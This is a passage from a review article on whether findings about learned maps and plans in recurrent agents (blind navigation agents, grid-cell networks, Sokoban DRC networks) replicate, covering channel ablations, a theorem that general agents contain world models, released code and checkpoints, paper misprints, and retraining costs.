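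In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then studied the 2024 network without decoders. They inspected all 96 channels (32 in each of the three layers) by hand and labelled 59 as path channels. For example, a high number at a square in a path channel for "right" means that a box on that square will later be pushed right. Separate long-term channels hold a second push for the same square until the first is done, which lets the network store two plans that cross.

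To test whether the network uses these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues set each channel's value from the previous step to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board and the other channels. This removes what the channel had stored but keeps its activity closer to normal than ordinary zeroing would. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to all the path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 other channels. Removing more channels might do more harm whatever they contain, so they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels. The share then fell by 41.3%, about four times as much as for the 37 other channels.

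They also edited channels to make the network choose a different next move, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| Decoder directions for boxes | 82.5% |
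| Decoder directions for the agent | 20.7% |

The scores in the first two rows are almost perfect but provide little evidence about planning, because those channels sit just before the output and hold only the next move. The path channels for boxes are better evidence. The path channels for the agent scored lower. The researchers attribute this to including moves where the agent was pushing a box, when these channels did not matter. The test is easier than the one Bush and colleagues used, because changing a single move counts as success, whereas their agent had to solve the level by a different route.

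The study goes furthest in explaining how the network builds a plan. Small sets of weights, called kernels, start a path next to a box or a target. Other kernels extend it one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, with a bias toward continuing straight ahead. Walls produce negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few squares, so that an alternative can grow. When paths conflict, stronger ones suppress weaker ones. Bush and colleagues had suggested this kind of two-way search after examining decoded plans, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the weights that carry it out. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, a network trained only on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level. This was a single level, but the result would be hard to explain if their account were badly wrong.

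The team analysed one training run in detail. For four more networks with different seeds, it labelled the channels automatically by how well they predicted later moves, and reports that this confirmed its findings. It also found the extension kernels in all four.

Together with Bush and colleagues' agent, that makes six separately trained DRC networks with a readable plan. If all six had come from the same training procedure, the lower bound on the share of networks from that procedure with a readable plan would be about 61%. There is less evidence that the plan affects behaviour, and it comes mainly from two of the six, Bush and colleagues' agent and the one Taufeeque and colleagues analysed in detail.

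All six networks also share a design that favours this result. Their hidden state is laid out like the board, and they apply the same weights at every square, so storing a plan square by square is a natural solution. The blind agents' hidden state has no such layout. Finding the same kind of plan in six Sokoban networks is therefore weak evidence that a network with an unstructured memory would develop the same kind of map each time.

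### How independent the teams are

Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both the study by Bush and colleagues and the 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, so the second is not fully independent of the first.

| Later study | What it repeats or tests | New agents | Authors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janny and colleagues | Bono and colleagues' robot navigator | Yes | All six of the earlier authors |
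| Janny and colleagues | The claim that navigators form maps | Yes | None with the blind-agent study |
| Bush and colleagues | Guez and colleagues' claim that DRC networks plan | Yes | None |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Bush and colleagues' account of the plan | Yes | One |

A shared author can carry assumptions from one study to the next, but the difference in method makes up for much of the overlap here. Bush and colleagues trained decoders to find the plan, while Taufeeque and colleagues read it from single channels and traced it to the weights. If the plan were an artifact of the decoders, we would not expect the weights to contain a mechanism that builds it.

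The two Sokoban teams have no author in common, but both used the network design of Guez and colleagues. If some quirk of that design made plans unusually easy to find, it would affect both studies. In a more independent test, people who worked on neither study would train a network whose hidden state is not arranged like the board.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically, in *General agents contain world models*, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. If the theorem applied to navigation agents, they would all have maps, and there would be much less need for replication.

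A world model here means an estimate of the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Goals are built from simple sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or in the very next step. The agent may have to achieve several sub-goals in order, and a goal can also offer alternatives, any of which counts as success. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at every goal up to depth n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

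The proof works by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose a robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that driving forward from a certain square succeeds with an unknown probability p. The robot gets a goal with two alternatives:

1. Begin by turning left, then drive forward from that square on 100 occasions and succeed at most k times.
2. Begin by turning right, then do the same and succeed more than k times.

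The robot has to commit itself with its first move. If k is 95 and p is 0.7, the first alternative is almost certain and the second almost impossible, so a competent robot turns left. If k is 40, it turns right. A researcher can ask about every k from 0 to 100, find where the robot switches, which will be near 70, and conclude that p is about 0.7. The researcher only needs to see the first move, so the robot never has to make the 100 attempts.

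For a deterministic agent, one that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, the error of this estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound is about 0.075. Increasing the depth to 10,001 makes it ten times smaller. The bound is less informative for rare events. If p is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than p itself, so an agent could satisfy it while assigning the event zero probability.

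The theorem requires a finite, unchanging environment in which every state can be reached from every other, and the agent must observe the state completely. At a depth of 1 the bound is infinite, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, retraining the agent ten times on different experience. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its accuracy improved with the depth of the goals the agents could handle.

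Any two agents that meet the theorem's conditions must yield nearly the same model, because both models have to be close to the truth. No decoding study can offer this kind of replicability. A researcher can check this agreement from the agents' choices alone, without their hidden states or a decoder that might supply part of the answer. But the theorem does not specify where in the network the knowledge is or in what form, so two agents could meet its conditions and have nothing in common internally. Richens and colleagues also stress that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

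Richens and colleagues are also sceptical of interventions as evidence. They argue that researchers risk assuming what they want to prove if they conclude that an agent has a world model because its behaviour adapts sensibly when they edit the supposed model. This objection seems too strong for experiments like those on Sokoban, where the edits could have failed and some did.

A transition model can amount to a map if the agent always operates in the same place. In a single house, a model of whether a forward step from each position succeeds also specifies where the walls are. When movements are exact, as in the blind-agent study, every probability is 0 or 1 and the bound falls to zero. An agent that could carry out sequences of tasks in one house would therefore have to encode its floor plan, at least if the house is treated as a finite set of positions. The floor plan could be stored in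 the agent's weights, as it was in the single-house agents of Wijmans and colleagues, which memorised their training house.

The map claim concerns a house the agent has never entered. On arrival, the agent does not know where the walls are, so it cannot perform nearly as well as an agent that does, and the theorem's main condition fails. An agent can bring its knowledge of dynamics, such as how far a forward step goes and what happens in a collision, from one house to the next. The theorem does not imply that it will record a new layout in its hidden state as it explores.

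*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the conditions by extending the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that agents observe only in part. For random agents, the guarantee requires δ to be below one half, because in the bets an agent that flips a coin for its first move and then plays well will succeed at least half as often as the best agent, even if it has no information about p. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to master fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

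The blind agents observe their environment only partially, but the extension still concerns agents that can pursue long sequences of sub-goals and choose between alternatives. The blind agents have never been given a goal of this kind, and their input can hold only one set of goal coordinates.

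## What released code, weights and data let others check

To repeat the blind-agent study, a team needs a simulator, several hundred scanned houses, and code to train and analyse the agents. What the original researchers released determines how much of this the team has to build itself and how much a reader can check without training anything.

### Which releases allow which repeats

| Released item | What it makes possible |
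|---|---|
| Environment, with its version number | Retraining, and any re-analysis that needs new walks |
| Training code | Retraining; a team doing a reimplementation can also look up missing details |
| Checkpoints | Re-analysis with any test, including ablation and intervention |
| Recorded hidden states, with the true floor plans | Re-analysis by decoding only |
| Decoder code | The original analysis, on old or new agents |
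| Evaluation episodes | Comparable scores in retraining and reimplementation |
| Raw results | New averages and error estimates, without a repeat of the study |

A conceptual replication can do without all of these, although its results are easier to compare if it uses the original measure.

Checkpoints let outsiders check the most with the least effort. With one, they can try a new decoder, switch off units or edit the hidden state to represent a wall, all without training an agent. The files are also small. A blind agent's LSTM with the dimensions that Wijmans and colleagues give has about 5.6 million weights, which take up about 22 megabytes.

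Recorded hidden states are useful when the houses are hard to obtain. The final hidden states of the 5,000 test walks would fill about 61 megabytes. Anyone with those states, the true floor plans and the trained decoder could recalculate each version of the IoU. But they could not test whether the agent uses the layout, because a recording does not show what the agent would have done if its hidden state had been edited.

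### What the teams released

| Study | Publicly available | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues, blind agents | Code, offered as documentation; the simulator | Retrain, after updating the code and obtaining the scans |
| Banino and colleagues, path-integration network | Training code and data | Retrain the network and score its units |
| Sorscher's team | Training code, a generator of simulated paths, one set of trained weights | Retrain; re-analyse one network |
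| Schaeffer's team, 2023 rejoinder | Part of the code, including settings for sweeps | Retrain with the same or other settings |
| Guez and colleagues | Sokoban levels | Train and test new agents on the same puzzles |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 network | Training code, checkpoints, settings, decoders | Re-analyse and retrain |
| Bush and colleagues | No release mentioned in the paper's main text | Reimplement, using the levels from Guez and colleagues |

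Wijmans and colleagues promised in their paper to release the code for their experiments. The software catalogue kandi reproduces the repository's description in its entry *emergence-of-maps*. The researchers write there that they intend the code as documentation, and they recommend building on the latest version of the simulator instead. They do not mention trained weights, and kandi lists no packaged releases or installation instructions. Someone who wants to try a better decoder may therefore have to ask the researchers for a checkpoint or train a new agent.

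The catalogue entry also lists no copies of the repository made by other developers and no reported problems. This fits the lack of published replications, but the figures are undated.

The agent with the depth camera may be easier to re-examine, because anyone who can get its checkpoint from the earlier project can repeat the decoding test.

In the grid-cell dispute, the release by Banino and colleagues covers only their supervised learning experiments. It leaves out the navigating agent that DeepMind (2018) describes, the only part of the study that involved reward. It also saves its results as a document of rate maps sorted from highest to lowest grid score, so a reader who looks only at the first page will see the most grid-like units and learn little about the rest.

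The repository *Grid cells in RNNs trained to path integrate*, for Sorscher's networks, includes programs that generate the simulated paths and place cells, so nobody has to obtain a dataset. It also includes one example set of trained weights, so a reader can examine a network with grid patterns immediately, but one example isn't enough to show how much networks vary.

### The most complete release

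Taufeeque's team published far more. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, in *Trained learned planners*, provide trained Sokoban networks of three designs, along with the settings of each run, decoders and sparse autoencoders. The main network has about 1.29 million weights, and its recommended checkpoint comes from just after two billion training steps. The download page, FAR AI's *learned-planner*, offers all this under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify and redistribute the files. (FAR AI is the research organisation behind the project.)

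The training code is also public, in AlignmentResearch's *Train Learned Planners*, along with lists of all the experiments the team ran to find errors and tune settings. The lists help outsiders judge how many networks the team trained before the ones in the paper. This matters because, as with seeds, a team that trains many networks and studies the best one may end up with an unusual network.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point users to the best network of each design, so a re-analysis of only those networks would be limited by the same selection. The other checkpoints offer a partial check. They come from networks trained with different settings, according to *learned planner*, the guide to loading them. Finding plans in these networks too would show that plans do not depend on one choice of settings. If some networks lacked plans, however, it would be hard to tell whether the settings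 or the seeds were responsible.

Checkpoints saved throughout training also let researchers study how an ability develops, which they can't do with only the finished network. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) explored how their network's planning ability develops. If the 50 early checkpoints that Bush and colleagues saved were available, another team could repeat the steering experiments on each one.

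For those experiments, outsiders would also need the 50 levels that Bush and colleagues designed by hand, each with a short and a long solution. A team that designed its own levels could easily make the agent more or less likely to take the long route, so its success rates would not be comparable with the original ones.

### Misprints in the blind-agent paper

The blind-agent paper's appendix shows why it helps to have the code as well as the description. For a successful episode, it prints the navigation score SPL as

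SPL = d / min(d, l)

where d is the length of the shortest path and l is the length of the agent's path. The standard formula uses the maximum:

SPL = d / max(d, l)

Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres long and the agent takes a route of 16 metres. The printed formula gives 10/10, or 1, which is a perfect score, while the standard formula gives 10/16, or 0.625. Under the printed formula, any agent that reaches the goal scores at least 1, however long its route. It can score more than 1 because stopping within 0.2 metres of the goal counts as success. An agent that stops after 9.9 metres would get 10/9.9, or about 1.01, whereas the standard formula would give it 1.

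A reader can spot this misprint without the code. The blind agents succeeded in 95.1% of episodes, so the printed formula would give them an average SPL of at least 95.1, but Wijmans and colleagues report 62.9. The wall-following algorithm reached every goal, so its SPL would be at least 100, but the reported score is 46. They also explain in the main text that an SPL of 50% means a path half as efficient as the shortest one, which is true only of the standard formula.

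Another formula in the same appendix is harder to correct from the results. It defines the average distance from the first agent's path to the second agent's, which the researchers use to measure how many detours the second agent leaves out. They write T for the number of points on the first path and N for the number on the second, but the formula swaps them. If the first path has 300 points and the second has 200, the formula averages over only the first 200 points of the first path and requires 300 points on the second.

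A programmer would notice the missing points because the program would fail, but fixing only that error would still leave out the last third of the first agent's path, including any detours there. The published detour figure of 0.52 metres is this average minus the average taken in the opposite direction, and it does not show which version of the formula the researchers used. They most likely used the whole path, and a quick check of their code would show whether they did.

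The misprint in the grid-cell papers was more serious because readers could not tell from the published results that the code used a different formula for the place-cell targets.

### When only the raw results will do

Code shows how researchers calculated a score, but not the score itself. For example, the blind-agent paper prints two IoU scores for the agent with the depth camera in an order that contradicts the surrounding sentence. A reader could tell which score belongs to the untrained network from a file of raw scores or from the checkpoint, but not from the code alone.

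Raw results matter even more for experiments that outsiders cannot run. In the robot study by Janny and colleagues, the 100% success rate with the default memory setting seems to come from 14 drives, while the rates it is compared with seem to come from 20. Another team with the robot's code and weights would still have to test it in a different building, or in the same building with the furniture moved. A list of the drives, each with its starting point, goal, memory setting and outcome, would let readers compare the settings on the same routes.

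A table of results for every test episode would also help answer questions the researchers never asked. Suppose the blind-agent study came with a table showing which agent ran each episode and how well the floor plan could be decoded from that agent's memory. Readers could then calculate how much the agents differ and check whether those with better maps take shorter paths.

### Software that changes

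Simulators and programming libraries change, so code that ran in 2018 may not run today. The grid-cell package by Banino and colleagues requires version 1.12 of TensorFlow, a library for training neural networks. Schaeffer's team had this problem with further code that Sorscher's team published after the review of its 2022 paper. That code was written for TensorFlow 1.14, which was already obsolete. According to FieteLab's *Sorscher 2022 Reproduction*, the repository for the 2023 rejoinder, Schaeffer's team rewrote it for PyTorch, another library.

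A rewrite like this falls between retraining and reimplementation. It keeps the original design, but translating the code can introduce errors or different default settings. If the new version fails to produce grids, the translation could be at fault. Loading the same weights into both programs and comparing their outputs on the same input can catch such mistakes. Comparing training runs cannot serve as this check, because small rounding differences can add up over many updates.

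Taufeeque's team made its software easier to run by packaging it in a container, a file that includes the libraries a program needs. The instructions put direct installation under the heading "May Fail" because one component is available only for Linux computers with a particular version of Python.

The blind-agent study's researchers recommend newer versions of the simulator. A team that follows this advice will be able to run the software, but its agents will train in a slightly different world. For example, if a newer version changed how far an agent slides when it walks into a wall at an angle, this could alter what the blind agents learn to remember, because they get information about walls only from collisions. If the maps then failed to appear, the team would not know whether the original finding was fragile or the simulator had changed too much.

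The new simulator is easy to test because the agents' movements contain no random error. If the original researchers published the actions and positions from a few hundred walks, another team could replay the actions in the new simulator and check that every position matches. Any mismatch would show where the two versions differ before anyone used computing time on training.

### Licences for the code and the houses

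According to Kandi, the blind-agent repository has no standard licence, which means all rights are reserved. Other researchers can read the code to check a formula, but they would be wise to ask permission before publishing a modified version. Adding a licence file would remove the doubt, as one does for the Sokoban networks.

For the scanned houses, Wijmans and colleagues direct readers to the distributors of Gibson and Matterport3D, and their references link to a separate agreement for each collection. A team therefore has to obtain the houses itself and check that the agreements allow its planned uses, including publishing floor plans drawn by a decoder.

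These agreements also affect which releases are practical. A checkpoint contains no scans, so it should be easier to share than a complete copy of the experiment. Recorded hidden states contain no scans either, but researchers can use them for decoding only if they also have the true floor plans, which come from the scans. Researchers could avoid the problem by repeating the main tests in computer-generated buildings, which anyone could recreate from a short piece of code and a seed. The Sokoban studies don't have this problem because their levels are free to download.

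### The cost of training again

Each blind agent took about two billion steps of experience on 16 graphics processors, but a repeat of the transplant experiment needs more than one agent per result. The original had five first agents. If each of them needs a separate second agent for each of the three starting memories (blank, untrained and trained) and for each direction of travel, the total is

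5 + 5 × 3 × 2 = 35 training runs

Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agents with the same procedure as the first. If the second agents also train for two billion steps each, the full experiment takes about 70 billion steps. Leaving out the return trips would reduce the total to 20 runs and still allow the main comparison.

Follow-up experiments can require even more computation. The researchers report that training agents with a fixed memory of 128 steps took 128 times as much as usual.

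Sokoban agents can take less compute to train, depending on how long researchers train them. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps, an eighth of what Taufeeque's team used for its main network. Someone who only wants to test a new decoder or intervention can use the released checkpoints without training an agent.

The availability of trained agents may influence which claims get tested. If researchers can download one agent but would need weeks to build another, they will tend to study the first, and evidence will accumulate around a few convenient networks.

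### Whether sharing has helped

The grid-cell dispute is the best example here of shared code changing a conclusion. Schaeffer's team could not have separated the effects of the path-integration task from those of the targets' shape using the papers alone. Sorscher's team then released more code, which also narrowed the disagreement, but too late for the reviewers of Schaeffer's 2022 paper to consider.

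Shared checkpoints have also made new studies possible, such as Mini and colleagues' study of another team's maze-solving networks. Researchers can reuse methods too. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) took the type of decoder that Bush and colleagues had developed and applied it to a separately trained network, so the two results are directly comparable.

Releasing code does not by itself lead to replication. The blind-agent code has been public for years, but no one seems to have used it to train new agents and test them for maps. Plausible reasons include the cost, the scans, the outdated simulator and how little credit researchers get for repeating someone else's experiment.

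Evidence from machine learning as a whole is less specific. In 2019 Edward Raff reported that he had tried to implement 255 papers without using their authors' code and had succeeded with 63.5% of them, so a written description is often enough, but far from always. In the same year, the NeurIPS conference began to encourage authors to submit code, and the share of accepted papers that came with code rose from about half to about three quarters. This is evidence that researchers will share more if a conference asks them to, but not that their results are more reliable.

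AI systems can now do some of this work. In CORE-Bench, a test introduced in 2024, a system receives the code and data from published papers and must reproduce their results. PaperBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, requires a system to reimplement the work from the paper, without the authors' code. The best systems initially scored about 21% on PaperBench and on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, but in December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of CORE-Bench's creators, declared that benchmark solved. If rerunning released code becomes routine, journals could check a decoding score before publication. Training the blind agents would still take billions of steps, even if an AI system wrote the code.

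### Errors that a rerun repeats

Rerunning the original code also repeats any mistakes in it. In the grid-cell dispute, the three main teams all used the same grid-scoring program, so an error in it would have affected both the original claims and the criticism. Similarly, the Sokoban studies all use the levels that Guez and colleagues released. If the program that generated those levels tends to produce puzzles that an agent can solve by extending paths square by square, training on them will favour that kind of planning in every network.

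A rerun also repeats choices that are not errors, such as the softmax targets in the grid-cell code or the exact coordinates that the blind agents receive.

A team can look for bugs in the analysis by running the code on data for which it already knows the right answer. To test a floor-plan decoder, the team could replace the agent's hidden states with random numbers. The decoder should then do no better than a guess based on typical houses, and a higher score would mean that the true floor plans are leaking into its input. The team could also build artificial hidden states that contain the floor plan, for instance by mixing the cells of a small map in a fixed way. If the decoder cannot recover the map from those states, it would be a poor test of whether an agent has one. Both checks take a few hours at most and don't require an agent.

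Shared choices are harder to detect because the code treats them as fixed, so the best use of a release may be to change it. A team could first confirm that the original settings reproduce the published result, then alter one choice at a time. If the map disappears, the altered choice is the likely reason, because the team already had the experiment working.
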